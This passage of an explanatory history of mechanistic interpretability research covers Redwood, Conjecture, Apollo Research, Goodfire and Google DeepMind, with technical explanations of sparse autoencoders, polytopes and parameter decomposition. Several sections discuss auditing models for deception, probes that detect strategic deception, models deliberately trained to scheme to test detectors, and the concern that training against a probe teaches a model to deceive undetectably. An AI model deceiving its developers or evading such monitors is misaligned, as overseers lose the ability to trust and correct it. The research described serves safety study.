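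Greenblatt expected the benchmark to be fairly easy to make, but the team took a long time to find settings they liked, and their weak models made many things harder. They had imagined improving their detection methods step by step, but again the simplest methods worked best. He still thinks the project was well motivated. He mostly blames himself for the poor execution, because he could have accepted simpler settings, and he doubts that the paper will be worth much unless Redwood follows it up.

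Shlegeris compares Redwood's project with OpenAI's research on weak-to-strong generalization, or how well a strong model can learn from a weaker one's supervision. He sees the two as similar in spirit, except that OpenAI used simpler settings and methods and got about a thousand times as much attention. Greenblatt attributes much of the difference in attention to promotion, and says Redwood's project took far less time.

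Redwood shrank during this period, from about 20 people in mid-2022, counting interns, to four full-time staff at one point in 2023. Some left because they were keen on interpretability and Redwood no longer was, and in some cases Shlegeris wanted them to go. The people working on the classifier that Redwood had tried to make impossible to fool also left, because that project was going badly, so the change of mind about interpretability explains only part of the loss. Redwood then turned mainly to AI control, the study of safeguards meant to limit the harm an AI can do even if it is working against its developers.

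### The founders' hindsight

Shlegeris now thinks it would have been better for Redwood to "not do interpretability, basically", and to spend the time working out how AI development might unfold and what a realistic safety plan would look like. He believes they would have reached their later ideas sooner, and that the work would have suited them better. He and Greenblatt like to think about what to do when time is short, resources are limited and an AI company is behaving recklessly. Ambitious interpretability gave them little chance to do so, because if it fully succeeded, developers wouldn't need to compromise on safety. They could simply check whether a model was plotting against them and, if it was, not release it.

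He also thinks that Redwood, given that it did interpretability, should have worked like a biologist with the first microscope. It would have taken a simple question about neural networks that nobody had tested, measured the answer in the most obvious way, reported it and moved on to a slightly harder one. Instead, Redwood mostly developed methods and then tried them out a little. One thing he has in mind is a tool that would train a language model on a single example and show how its answers to some other question change.

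The two regrets are compatible. Small studies would not have reverse-engineered a model, but they would have let Redwood find out with little effort whether it was learning anything from the approach. Shlegeris says he would have continued until they had either learned something or collected surprisingly many observations without learning anything. Redwood had no such rule in 2022, when it was spending months on single projects.

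Greenblatt puts more of the blame on research judgment. He thinks Redwood's researchers had poor instincts about when to give up on an idea and how to produce a crude first version of one. He is less sure that they were wrong to be ambitious, and wonders whether Redwood has overcorrected by now making too few ambitious bets. He thinks safety researchers in general have crowded into a few old ambitious projects and many modest ones.

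Greenblatt's own suggestions for new research still involve looking inside models. Current language models do much of their reasoning in words people can read. Future models might reason in vectors of numbers, and Greenblatt would like researchers to train a decoder to translate them. He also suggests studying how models make decisions in pursuit of goals, without first explaining every component. He points out that people can learn how crows make decisions without knowing how their neurons work.

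### Bad execution or an impossible goal

Redwood may have failed because it did the research badly, in which case a better group might still succeed. Outside critics who reviewed Redwood as it was moving away from interpretability gave some support to this explanation. They counted just over $21 million in funding, about a third of it for running an office shared with other groups, and thought the published research was underwhelming for the money. They also found few senior people. Redwood's most experienced machine-learning researcher had spent four years at OpenAI, which they considered comparable to the experience of a new PhD graduate.

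The critics argued that Redwood expanded projects before enough experienced researchers had examined them. They had heard that many bootcamp projects failed for lack of mentorship, and they questioned why Redwood would train people in a research programme it planned to leave within about six months. But they praised its willingness to change direction. Some of their evidence came from private conversations and unpublished work, which makes it hard to check.

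Redwood's inexperience could explain the wasted months, but not the low score of the standard account of induction heads, because that account came from Anthropic. The critics' own comparison also suggests that the limits went beyond Redwood. They considered the indirect object paper no more impressive than two papers by pairs of researchers with far fewer resources, but they had picked those two from the best work done elsewhere. If Redwood's best paper was about as good as these, poor research cannot be the main reason it explained so little.

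Redwood's test, causal scrubbing, could also have been at fault. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, a project that Redwood supported, found wrong explanations that pass it. The test averages the loss over many inputs, so errors can cancel. If a model's losses on two inputs are 0.2 and 0.4, and swapping activations changes them to 0.4 and 0.2, the average is still 0.3, so the explanation looks perfect. This fault makes explanations look better than they are, so it can't account for low scores. Swapping activations could cause low scores in another way, because it may put a model into a state that it never reaches in normal use, where it may perform badly even though the explanation is right.

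Shlegeris and Greenblatt give an argument for the more pessimistic reading, that the goal may be out of reach. A biologist can describe a cell in terms of proteins without following every atom, because the atoms in a protein are attached and interact with each other far more than with anything else. They see no similar groups among the activations in a neural network. There may therefore be no good level of description above the network's own arithmetic, and any simpler account would leave a lot out. Greenblatt adds that the training process, like evolution, has no tendency to produce things that people can easily understand.

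The argument is plausible, but it rests on an analogy and on what Redwood's researchers saw in small models. Greenblatt himself says that emergent structure might still make networks understandable, and that proteins are a poor level of analysis for many questions in biology.

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* reviews the field's methods from feature visualisation in 2015 onwards, and concludes that companies and institutes have spent millions of dollars on findings that caused short-term excitement but did not last. On the other side, *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* compares people who do without such theories to epidemiologists who claim not to need genetics. It accepts that doubting a new and untested theory is reasonable, but argues that doubting theories in general is a bad long-term bet. It also calls for work on problems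 that matter instead of toy ones, which is close to what Redwood came to want.

Redwood's results support a narrower conclusion than either reading, which is that researchers using the tools of 2022 had only partial explanations of small models. Other groups' explanations had gaps too. These gaps are a reason to distrust those explanations, and perhaps to work on something else, but they are weak evidence about later methods. The sparse autoencoder results of 2023 came too late to affect Redwood's decision.

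### The 2023 dialogue

*How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) is a debate from December 2023, by which time researchers could take sparse autoencoders into account. It took place on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish, and was moderated by Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum. Greenblatt and Shlegeris were sceptical, and Nanda was more hopeful. Still, the sceptics thought mechanistic interpretability deserved some resources, and Nanda agreed that it was not yet useful for anything outside interpretability itself.

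They disagreed most about how much of a model an explanation has to cover. Greenblatt roughly estimated that an explanation of a large model has to recover 99 per cent of its performance. He reasoned that most of a language model's advantage over simple word statistics comes from basic abilities, such as grammar, that even weak models have. In an example with invented numbers, a program that uses only word frequencies has a loss of 7, an older language model has a loss of 2.1 and the newest has a loss of 2. An explanation that recovers 98 per cent of the newest model's advantage over the program has a loss of 2.1, the same as the older model's, so it may have missed everything that only the newest model can do.

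Greenblatt thought the real gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was about this size, though he said he should check the numbers. So an explanation of 90 per cent of GPT-4 might cover only abilities that nobody worries about.

Nanda called this "a compelling point" but did not accept the threshold. He thought GPT-4 was better mainly because it got a few crucial things right that GPT-3.5 got wrong, so researchers could study those things directly. He also suspected that the tests themselves caused some of the performance loss. Replacing part of a model with an average or with activations from another input disturbs everything downstream, so the model may perform worse for reasons unrelated to the explanation. One of the sceptics replied that he saw no reason to attribute the loss to the tests when the explanation could simply be wrong.

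Nanda came close to agreeing with the sceptics on one point. He was fairly pessimistic about listing every feature in a model to show that none was deceptive, and thought the list might have to be something like 99.9 per cent complete. Elhage and colleagues had considered this approach promising a year earlier.

The two sides also read the same evidence differently. Nanda cited induction heads and a neuron that responds to French text as signs that models have real structure, when they could have been an incomprehensible mess. The sceptics replied that a model may contain several "French" neurons, which cannot all do the same thing, so the label may leave out most of what each one contributes. They also claimed that induction heads do not exist, if the term means heads that induction explains well. They said that code performing strict induction might recover 10 to 20 per cent of what a so-called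 induction head contributes.

Nanda's best example was a head in GPT-2 small that suppresses copying, making the model less likely to repeat a word that has already appeared. Researchers he had supervised could account for 77 per cent of the head's effect across ordinary text, or 30 to 40 per cent with a more specific explanation. He was encouraged, partly because they had found almost no cases where the head mattered for some other reason. One of the sceptics did not consider 30 to 40 per cent a complete explanation. Both reactions are reasonable, because the result is impressive as a description of one component but far from the reliability that an audit for deception would need.

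The sceptics doubted that even translating a model completely into a huge program, with every variable making sense to a person, would settle whether the model was deceptive. Researchers might still fail to foresee how the parts would interact. Finding evidence of deception would be easier than ruling it out, because a single convincing example is enough. Habryka suggested watching for features linked to murder or deception that become active when the model answers an innocent question. The sceptics thought a probe trained to detect those concepts would do this better. Nanda agreed that a probe was the obvious first thing to try, though he would trust an SAE feature somewhat more if researchers could find one.

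It is also hard to test whether any such tool works. Researchers can deliberately train a model to scheme and see whether the tool catches it, but the sceptics saw no fair way to limit the training methods. A model trained with only simple methods may be much easier to catch than one that learned to scheme by itself, but if any method is allowed, researchers can design the model to defeat a tool that might have worked on a natural case.

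Both sides wanted more practical projects. Nanda hoped that his students could explain why models refuse requests, why certain prompts get round refusals and why models make things up. By one sceptic's definition of success, no interpretability project had yet succeeded on a model trained for a real task, and he said he would be "shocked and very impressed" if one did. The sceptics were willing to support the work for a while even if it did worse than other methods, as long as someone compared them. They also proposed a harder test, in which researchers would derive an explanation from a large model, add it to a small one and see whether this closed 80 per cent of the gap on a task that only the large model does well. Greenblatt and Shlegeris expected this to fail, but Shlegeris urged Nanda to try.

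The participants regretted that they had reached no agreement, but Nanda later moved closer to the sceptics' view. In a July 2025 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, he said he no longer hoped to reverse-engineer models fully and regarded mechanistic interpretability as one useful tool among many.

In the comments, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that the field should look for small sets of variables that almost completely determine some other part of a network. He thought each such finding would rule out many interactions, and so would be useful long before anyone understood the whole network. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that researchers were already trying to do exactly this, but that it was hard. He said that even for one piece of behaviour, nobody recovered 99 per cent of the loss with a reasonably small set of parts.

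Another commenter, Lucius Bushnaq, questioned whether SAEs find the concepts that a model uses. He imagined a network that draws animals. Its first half turns a request into 50 numbers for qualities such as furriness, size and tail length, and its second half draws a picture from those numbers. An SAE trained on the second half would probably find items for "giraffe" and "elephant", because each animal is rare and the sparsity penalty favours rare things. But the second half doesn't use the concept of a giraffe. Given suitable numbers, it could draw a unicorn even if none had appeared in its training. The SAE's items would reflect a pattern in the pictures people ask for, and researchers would learn little from them about how the network draws.

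A commenter, nostalgebraist, replied that language models are different, because they can do an enormous number of tasks but do roughly one at a time. If a model seldom draws animals, a quality that matters for drawing them is also rare, so an SAE with a limited dictionary may well pick out the quality instead of the animal. The researcher Sam Marks described a partial test. He and his colleagues trained SAEs on a small language model, then again after replacing its weights with random ones. If SAEs merely found patterns in the text, both sets should have looked good. With random weights, the most interesting items responded to single tokens, and most of the others had no obvious meaning. With the real weights, the items looked much better. SAEs therefore pick up something the network has learned, although a network can hold information about giraffes without using it in the way the label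 suggests.

### Segerie's case against most theories of impact

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie had published a more sweeping attack earlier the same year, and one of the dialogue's sceptics said it had dissuaded him from writing something similar. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (Segerie, 2023) reviewed the ways people hoped interpretability would reduce the risks from AI. Segerie said he had never seen anyone in industry use a particular method for showing which parts of an image a classifier relies on. He joked that research on induction heads might be on course to rediscover simple text matching. He conceded that remarks like these were "based on feeling", and that most interpretability researchers were not yet trying to be useful.

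His more serious argument was that, for any particular purpose, some method other than interpretability would probably work better. He thought that auditing a model for deception was out of reach, and that interpretability would not help people predict what future systems would be like. Even a complete solution would leave many dangers that have nothing to do with deceptive models. He also believed that too many junior researchers were choosing interpretability over other technical work. He thought the best argument for it was that it attracted students to AI safety.

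The first of these claims matches what Redwood had concluded from its own projects, but Segerie went further. The sceptic in the *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* dialogue thought Segerie was wrong to extend his pessimism about reverse-engineering to much less ambitious uses of model internals. The sceptic also thought Segerie should have said more clearly that a speculative bet can be worth some money even when nobody can explain exactly how it would pay off.

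Segerie later reviewed his post and withdrew part of it. He admitted that he had been too confident about SAEs, which worked better than he had expected after friends had tried the idea without success. He had also been too dismissive of controlling a model through its activations, which he had considered little more than another form of prompting. He no longer thought that publishing interpretability research was likely to be dangerous. He said that calling it "out of reach" to audit for deception with interpretability was now slightly too strong, and claimed only that such auditing was much simpler without it.

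He still doubted that researchers could get a complete list of features. He argued that reconstructing 65 per cent of the variation in a model's activations would give a very poor copy of the model. An SAE could also completely miss a dangerous behaviour that its training text never triggered. He saw little progress on reverse-engineering, and thought the indirect object circuit was still roughly the most interesting one found in a language model.

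He also still believed that other methods were usually better, and wrote that he could not name a mechanistic technique that beat the standard alternatives on a realistic task outside interpretability. But the same review mentions a possible exception. Developers at Sieve used SAE features to stop a language model from doing something unwanted in prompts of more than 10,000 tokens, where it tended not to follow written instructions. They reported that this worked better than the other methods and had almost no effect on unrelated prompts. Segerie found the result interesting but thought it might still be a toy example.

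## Conjecture and Apollo Research, whose researchers took the work elsewhere

Lee Sharkey has worked on roughly the same problem for three employers. At Conjecture, he helped show that a sparse autoencoder could recover features from superposition. At Apollo Research, which he co-founded in 2023, his team began to take apart a network's weights instead of its activations. By mid-2025 he had moved to Goodfire, an interpretability company. Conjecture and Apollo turned to other work. Neither Conjecture's announcement of its new direction nor Apollo's 2026 account of its work cites a failed experiment as the reason, so their decisions are harder to learn from than Redwood's.

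### Polytopes

Conjecture's researchers doubted that directions were the right unit for describing a network. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) report that lengthening an activation vector without changing its direction can change its meaning as well as its strength. When they scaled up an image classifier's activations for a picture of a cougar, the classifier labelled it a cheetah. If direction alone carried the meaning, the label should have stayed the same.

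Suppose a network has inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ and two neurons, $A = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)$ and $B = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 1)$. It outputs "cat" if $A - 6B$ is positive and "dog" if it is negative. For the input (2, 0.8), $A$ is 1 and $B$ is 0, so the output is "cat". Doubling the input to (4, 1.6) keeps its direction the same but switches $B$ on. Now $A$ is 3 and $B$ is 0.6, so $A - 6B$ is −0.6 and the output is "dog".

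Each neuron is on at one side of a flat boundary in the space of possible inputs and off at the other. These boundaries divide the space into regions called polytopes. No neuron switches on or off within a polytope, so the whole network computes a single linear formula there. In the example, the formula is $x_1 - 1$ where only $A$ is on and $x_1 - 6x_2 + 5$ where both neurons are on. A direction has the same meaning throughout a polytope but may not have that meaning outside it.

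Black and colleagues proposed treating a group of neighbouring polytopes as the network's unit of meaning. Crossing a single boundary switches only one neuron on or off, so neighbours usually have similar formulas. The researchers labelled each polytope with a string of ones and zeros recording which neurons were on, and measured the distance between two polytopes by counting the digits that differed.

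The Conjecture researchers expected polytopes, which are small regions of activation space, to have a single meaning even where directions had several. They used a standard algorithm to group similar activations in InceptionV1 and GPT-2 small. Most groups had one meaning, such as a type of animal, strings of DNA or a particular emotional state. The grouping also worked when they recorded only whether each neuron was active, not how strongly. But when they used an ordinary statistical method to find directions in GPT-2 small, those mostly had one meaning too. The results therefore fit what the researchers expected of polytopes, but didn't clearly show that polytopes were better than directions.

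The researchers also predicted that a trained network would put more boundaries between pictures of different things than between pictures of the same thing. It did, by a small margin that grew in later layers, while an untrained network did not. They also expected the classifier to change its answer where boundaries were dense, so that boundary density could be used to measure how far one can stretch an activation before its meaning changes. This was only partly right. Boundaries were densest when the researchers shrank the activations towards zero, but the classifier often changed its answer at large scales, where there were few boundaries.

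The proposal also makes a network harder to describe. The number of polytopes grows exponentially with the number of neurons, and a researcher can no longer assume that a direction means the same thing everywhere. Black and colleagues said they were not sure whether the gains justified the added difficulty.

One commenter on *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* pointed out that polytopes describe any ReLU network, even one with random weights, so a correct description is not necessarily a useful one. The commenter also thought Conjecture had misunderstood the case for directions, which does not assume that networks are linear throughout. A network can use a nonlinear step to turn one set of meaningful directions into another, and researchers want to explain the circuit that carries out that step. This is a good reason to keep studying directions, though Conjecture had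 not proposed abandoning them. The cougar example still shows that a direction's meaning can depend on the length of the activation vector.

### Features with an answer key

Nobody knows which features a real network contains, so researchers who look for them can't check their findings against the right answer. Sharkey, Beren Millidge and Dan Braun avoided this problem by creating artificial activations from features they had chosen themselves. Conjecture's interim research report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, from December 2022, describes the results.

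They picked 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space to serve as features, twice as many as there were dimensions. Each artificial activation was a sum of about five features, with random strengths between 0 and 1. To make the data more realistic, they made some features more common than others and some more likely to occur together. Then they trained SAEs on the activations alone.

To score an SAE, they found the dictionary item closest in direction to each true feature. They measured the match by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, and averaged it over all the features. The best SAEs recovered almost every feature. This slightly surprised the researchers, who had thought an SAE might reconstruct the activations well from the wrong directions. That happened when they set the sparsity penalty too low, but any penalty from about 0.03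 to 0.3 worked, and so did dictionaries up to eight times larger than necessary.

They had less success with a real language model, which was small, with six layers and 31 million parameters. They didn't know the model's true features, so they compared dictionaries of different sizes. Two good dictionaries should largely agree because both would contain the correct features, whereas bad ones could be wrong in many different ways. The dictionaries did largely agree on the artificial data, but on the language model their average similarity never rose much above 0.4.

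The researchers also looked for dictionary items that had stopped activating. On the artificial data, such items were a sign that the dictionary was too big or the penalty too high. They found none on the language model, even with a dictionary of more than 100,000 items, and took this as very weak evidence that the model had over 100,000 features in superposition. If so, finding the features of the largest models might cost more than training those models had. The researchers were starting to find building models without superposition more attractive.

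Poor training probably caused much of this trouble. In April 2023, the researchers tried again on a tiny language model, with only 64 neurons in the layer they studied. *A small update to the Sparse Coding interim research report* tentatively estimates that this layer had between 512 and 1,024 features. About 600 were easy to label, including one for a full stop just after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr". This time the results looked much more like those from the artificial data, and the researchers suspected that they had severely undertrained the earlier SAEs.

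Others soon confirmed the result on artificial data. *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, a replication from June 2023, provided new code because the original was proprietary, and mentions that Trenton Bricken at Anthropic had also replicated the work. Sharkey supervised the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which applied SAEs to larger language models. In a later review of the December post, he guessed the post had sped up this line of research by 0.1 to 4 months. He regretted publishing the figure of 100,000 because many people had taken it more seriously than he intended.

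Sharkey's review also lists problems that SAEs leave unsolved. They find directions that are easy to separate in the activations, which may not be the ones the network uses, and he thought the resulting features were probably too fine-grained. They also do not show how features combine into circuits, and they tend to underestimate how strong a feature is. A commenter illustrated the underestimation with an SAE that has to reconstruct the number 2, with a penalty equal to its output $x$. The loss is $(2 - x)^2 + x$, which is smallest at $x = 1.5$, so even the best possible SAE underestimates the number.

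Sharkey did not see any of this as a reason to stop. He had left Conjecture by then, and he said that he and his collaborators were working on every problem on the list.

### Cognitive emulation

Conjecture announced its new direction in February 2023, about two months after the SAE post. *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) describes it as the company's new primary safety proposal. Conjecture would build systems that reason roughly as people do, in steps people can follow, instead of training a powerful system and then trying to understand it. It wanted systems that are "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess."

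The aim was to imitate human reasoning without copying the brain. A component could be a neural network or an ordinary program, as long as it produced the same results as a person's reasoning and did nothing unexpected in the background. As a test, Conjecture proposed that if an arrangement of people can do a task safely, replacing them with the new systems should not change the arrangement's behavior much.

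Conjecture's main reason was that it considered the usual way of building AI intrinsically dangerous. Companies make a model more capable by adding computing power to a process that nobody understands, so they cannot predict what the model will be able to do. Conjecture called this unexplained computation "Magic" and noted that people had discovered many of GPT-3's abilities only long after its release. If engineers used as little of it as possible and kept track of where they used it, they might be able to keep a system's abilities within a human range, which laws and institutions have some experience of dealing with.

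Conjecture acknowledged that its plan would be a slower way to reach AGI. It compared the plan to Deep Blue, the chess computer that needed a lot of specialised human work, and faster approaches to AlphaZero, which is simpler in some ways and much stronger. It gave few technical details because it thought other companies were racing to build the most powerful systems they could, so outsiders had little information to judge whether the plan would work.

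The announcement does not discuss giving up interpretability. It recommends learning as much as possible from existing systems before building more capable ones, and it names Olah among the people who had proposed similar ideas. In 2019, Olah had hoped that engineers would one day design networks deliberately, but he expected to reach that point by first interpreting existing networks.

Connor Leahy, who ran Conjecture, came closer to giving a reason the next month in a talk at MIT, *Barriers to Mechanistic Interpretability for AGI Safety* (Leahy, 2023). He argued that mechanistic interpretability would probably be dangerous on balance, because most of it would help people build more capable systems without helping them oversee those systems. He also objected on technical grounds that an AGI would keep learning and would do much of its thinking through its surroundings, as a person does with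 notes, so understanding only its network would miss much of what determines its behaviour.

Leahy's technical point is a fair warning about the limits of interpretability alone. When an AI agent writes itself a plan and follows it later, part of its reasoning is in a file, which matters as much as the weights. But the agent still has to read the file and decide what to do, and that happens inside the network. Leahy's argument does not depend on how well Conjecture's own experiments had gone. The polytope results were mixed, but the SAE results were improving around the time Conjecture changed direction.

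Many of Conjecture's interpretability researchers left after the change, and the June replication already described Sharkey, Millidge and Braun as former employees. In a comment on *Cognitive Emulation*, one reader said the announcement had greatly lowered their expectations of the company. They thought a small organisation is most useful when it produces work others can build on, as Conjecture had with interpretability, whereas the new plan would matter only if Conjecture was extraordinarily successful. Another liked the plan because it was so different from what everyone else was doing.

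Other groups took up the work on sparse autoencoders within months, while Conjecture went on to develop a more commercial version of its idea. Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* recommends building AI out of components that automate real workflows, with language models trained for specific, predictable tasks and used sparingly. Nobody fully understands even those language models, so the plan reduces the need for interpretability but does not remove it.

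### Apollo Research's two teams

Apollo Research launched in London in May 2023. Its main concern was deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing its own. One team would run evaluations, which test how a model behaves, and another would study the model's internals. When Apollo advertised for staff that August, it argued that combining them would give stronger assurance than behavioural tests alone.

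Lucius Bushnaq and Dan Braun, who had come from Conjecture, led Apollo's interpretability work with guidance from Sharkey. Apollo said it had more ideas than people to try them, and that it was keeping its main approach secret for now in case the information was dangerous.

In May 2024, Apollo published two pieces of research directly relevant to Sharkey's complaints about SAEs. One looked for dictionary items that matter to what the network does, rather than ones that only help reconstruct its activations. The other, *The Local Interaction Basis*, looked for features that are relevant to the network's computation and that each interact with only a few others. AI Alignment Forum's *Apollo Research (org)* lists eleven authors for it, with Bushnaq first.

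A basis is a set of directions for describing a space, and the same activations can look complicated in one basis and simple in another. For example, suppose a layer has two activations, $a_1$ and $a_2$, which feed two neurons in the next layer. One neuron responds to $a_1 + a_2$ and the other to $a_1 - a_2$. Each activation affects both neurons, so researchers have four connections to explain. If they describe the layer by the sum and the difference instead, there are only two connections, one for each neuron. And if the next layer had only the first neuron, they could ignore the difference, however much it varied.

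This addresses two of the problems on Sharkey's list, because it selects directions by their effect on the next layer and makes the connections between features easier to read. But a basis in the mathematical sense has no more directions than the space has dimensions, so it cannot give every feature in superposition its own direction, which is a serious limitation for language models.

### Taking apart the weights

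By December 2024, Apollo Research was working on a different method. Its *18-month update* (2024), published that month, does not mention the Local Interaction Basis. The update says that finding a feature does not immediately show how the network's weights compute it, and it describes an attempt to split up the weights themselves, which Apollo called sparse parameter decomposition at the time. Apollo published an attribution-based version in January 2025, and a later version is called stochastic parameter decomposition.

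The toy model from the discussion of SAEs shows what such a split might look like. It stores dog, car and boat in two activations, in directions 120 degrees apart. If the model has one input for each animal or vehicle, its weights are

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 & -0.5 \\ 0 & 0.87 & -0.87 \end{pmatrix}$$

where the columns belong to dog, car and boat. These weights are the sum of three simpler matrices:

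$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.87 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & -0.5 \\ 0 & 0 & -0.87 \end{pmatrix}$$

When the input is a car, only the middle matrix is needed to produce the output. Each matrix is a small mechanism with one job, even though all three use the same two activations.

In Apollo's method, the parts must add up to the original weights, which keeps the description faithful to the network. Each input should need as few parts as possible, and each part should be as simple as possible. For example, splitting $W$ by rows instead of columns would give only two parts, one for each activation, but a car would need both, and so would a boat. If the three inputs are equally common and never appear together, the row split uses 1.67 parts per input on average and the column split uses one.

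The toy example is easy because the right split is visible in the matrix. In a large network, a mechanism may be spread over several layers, and the method has to find it by training. The update describes six months of work on toy models that Apollo had designed to test particular choices in the method. It reports encouraging results and remaining challenges. A reader called the work the most exciting in the field since SAEs. In *All of Lee Sharkey's Comments + Replies*, Sharkey agreed, provided that it could be made more robust and work at larger scale, which he thought it could.

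Bushnaq had warned in the 2023 debate that an SAE might find an item for "giraffe" in a network that does not use the concept. A method that takes apart the weights should have a better chance of finding the mechanisms the network uses. Toy models cannot show whether it does so in a language model.

### Deception probes and Apollo's change of focus

While some of Apollo's researchers took apart toy models, others tried to detect deception in large language models. They tested several tools that use a model's internals, including simple probes, to see whether these would still work in realistic settings where the model acts as an agent. The December update says that probes could be one safeguard among several but were "not reliable enough on their own". Apollo published *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* in February 2025, twelve days after the first paper on parameter decomposition.

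Apollo could try its probes on current models immediately, whereas in 2024 it was still trying to make parameter decomposition work on networks built for the purpose. But even the probes, the more practical project, did not provide enough assurance to make up for the weaknesses of behavioural tests, which was what Apollo wanted from interpretability.

In the same update, Apollo said it wanted a larger interpretability team and more varied projects. It saw many flaws in existing methods, "some of which we helped develop", and thought that research elsewhere followed the AI companies' interests too closely. It hoped to become the main centre for interpretability outside those companies and was looking for a large funder. A philanthropist had already commissioned a proposal for a programme to support the field, and Sharkey wrote his 2025 review of open problems partly to prepare for it.

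Apollo's interpretability work seems to have shrunk within months. In *41*, a June 2025 episode of his podcast about AI safety research, Filan (2025) introduced Sharkey as a researcher at Goodfire who had recently left Apollo. The latest interpretability post on LessWrong's *Apollo Research (org)*, a page that collects posts about Apollo, is from April 2025 and covers how to train probes, though such pages are often incomplete. Stefan Heimersheim, who had worked on both parameter decomposition and deception detection, also left. According to his profile, *Stefan Heimersheim*, he moved to FAR.AI, another safety organisation, and then to Google DeepMind.

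Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) lists scheming, monitoring and governance as the company's three areas of work and does not mention interpretability. Apollo now studies whether training will make future models scheme against their developers, and it sells Watcher, a tool that looks for bad behaviour in coding agents and can block it. At the time of the update, it was also opening an office in Washington.

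The update says evaluations are no longer Apollo's first priority because tests of today's models cannot reveal what the next generation will do. It does not explain the shift away from interpretability, and no explanation has turned up elsewhere. Apollo's change of focus is therefore poor evidence about the method. The record shows only that Apollo wanted to expand its interpretability work in December 2024, that its leading interpretability researcher had left by June 2025, and that Apollo did not mention the work when describing itself in May 2026.

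### Goodfire

Sharkey's research continued at Goodfire with little change. According to his profile at MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, his Goodfire team has worked on attribution-based and stochastic parameter decomposition. Goodfire was founded to develop interpretability and find uses for it, so unlike Conjecture or Apollo, it could hardly stop working on it without changing its basic purpose.

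Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*, a July 2025 essay by Eric Ho, argues for continuing interpretability research. Ho points out that people have learned a great deal about living things by studying them at different levels. He says neural networks should be easier to study, because researchers can read every weight and activation and repeat any experiment. He guesses that fewer than 150 people work full-time on interpretability, so he thinks it would be premature to give up. He also cites Goodfire's study of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, in which researchers could recover a species' place on the tree of life from the model's activations.

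Shlegeris and Greenblatt had drawn the opposite conclusion from the comparison with biology, because they doubted that a network has natural parts as a cell does. Ho's point about access does not resolve this doubt, since Redwood could also read every weight in its small models and still could not find a short description of how they chose between "is" and "was". The Evo 2 result is a better reply, because it shows that at least some of what a model learns has a structure people recognise. But most of the model could still have no simple description, and Ho himself says nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour researchers will eventually be able to explain.

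Ho's essay had already mentioned using interpretability to shape how models are built, and in 2026 Goodfire made this central to its plans. Thomas McGrath calls the approach intentional design in Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. Developers normally train a model, test it, adjust the training and try again. McGrath wants them to see what the model is about to learn from each piece of training data and to choose which parts it should keep.

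His example is a text in which someone does simple arithmetic while talking like a pirate. A model trained on many such texts gets better at arithmetic and also starts to talk like a pirate. For each text, training produces a gradient, which indicates how to change the model so that it predicts the text better. Goodfire splits the gradient up by SAE feature. If feature $i$ has direction $f_i$ and strength $c_i(t)$ at token $t$, and $g(t)$ is the gradient with respect to the activations there, the feature's score over $T$ tokens is

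$$s_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_i(t)\, f_i \cdot g(t)$$

A score far from zero means that training on the text would affect that feature. In the pirate example, the features that stand out include arithmetic, pirate speech, and some unexpected ones, such as a feature for sentences that begin with "So". A developer could then keep the arithmetic and reject the rest. Eventually, a language model with written instructions might make that choice for every example.

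McGrath says that the obvious way to reject the pirate speech, deleting its direction from the gradient, fails because training on the data still rewards talking like a pirate and the model learns another way to represent it. He says that other algorithms avoid this problem, but admits that ordinary methods could also deal with the pirate speech, such as giving the model pairs of answers with and without the accent. The pirate example therefore leaves Redwood's question about simpler baselines open.

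The plan also requires less from interpretability than Olah wanted in 2019. McGrath thinks developers can make useful progress without a complete account of a model, starting with broad traits such as caution or wordiness. He likes that success can be measured practically, by whether the tools make training produce the result developers want. This is much closer to what Redwood's leaders came to ask for than to decompiling a network like a computer program, although Goodfire still hopes to understand and design whole circuits later.

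Critics worry that this kind of training would ruin the tools people need to check models. If developers use a probe to penalise deception, the model may learn to deceive in a way the probe cannot detect. The probe would then show no deception, leaving the developers worse off than if they had never trained against it.

McGrath accepts that crude versions have this fault, but he says fairly simple changes have prevented it in Goodfire's experiments. In a project to stop a language model from making things up, Goodfire used a probe to provide the reward and ran it on a frozen copy of the model. Training could change the model's own activations but not the copy's, so the model could earn a better reward only by writing different text. The approach kept working over billions of tokens of training. To Goodfire's surprise, the probe could still detect invented claims when applied to the trained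 model itself.

This is encouraging, but a model could still learn to write false text that the frozen copy does not detect. Invented facts are also an easier test than deception, because researchers can check a fact against the world, whereas a deceptive model might have plans that nobody knows how to check. The results also came from Goodfire itself, which had not yet published the full study when McGrath wrote.

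The objection also applies more generally to tools that developers want to reserve for a final check. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has suggested using interpretability as an independent check on a finished model. McGrath agrees that this is in tension with using it in training, and suggests different tools for the two jobs. Training needs tools that take little compute, such as SAEs and parameter decomposition, because they have to run constantly. The final check could use slower methods, such as AI agents that spend a long time investigating the model.

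The separation works only to the extent that the tools differ. McGrath notes that the most successful methods so far share an assumption about how models represent things, so a model that learned to escape one might also escape the others. He is more hopeful about tools that rely less on that assumption, but says every proposed solution is hypothetical and needs extensive testing before it is used on a frontier model.

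## Google DeepMind's decision to put less work into sparse autoencoders

In 2023, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to reverse-engineer how language models answer multiple-choice questions and how they recall facts. Both attempts only partly succeeded, which disappointed the team. It then put much of its effort into sparse autoencoders (SAEs), but announced in March 2025 that it would work on them less.

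### Multiple-choice questions and athletes

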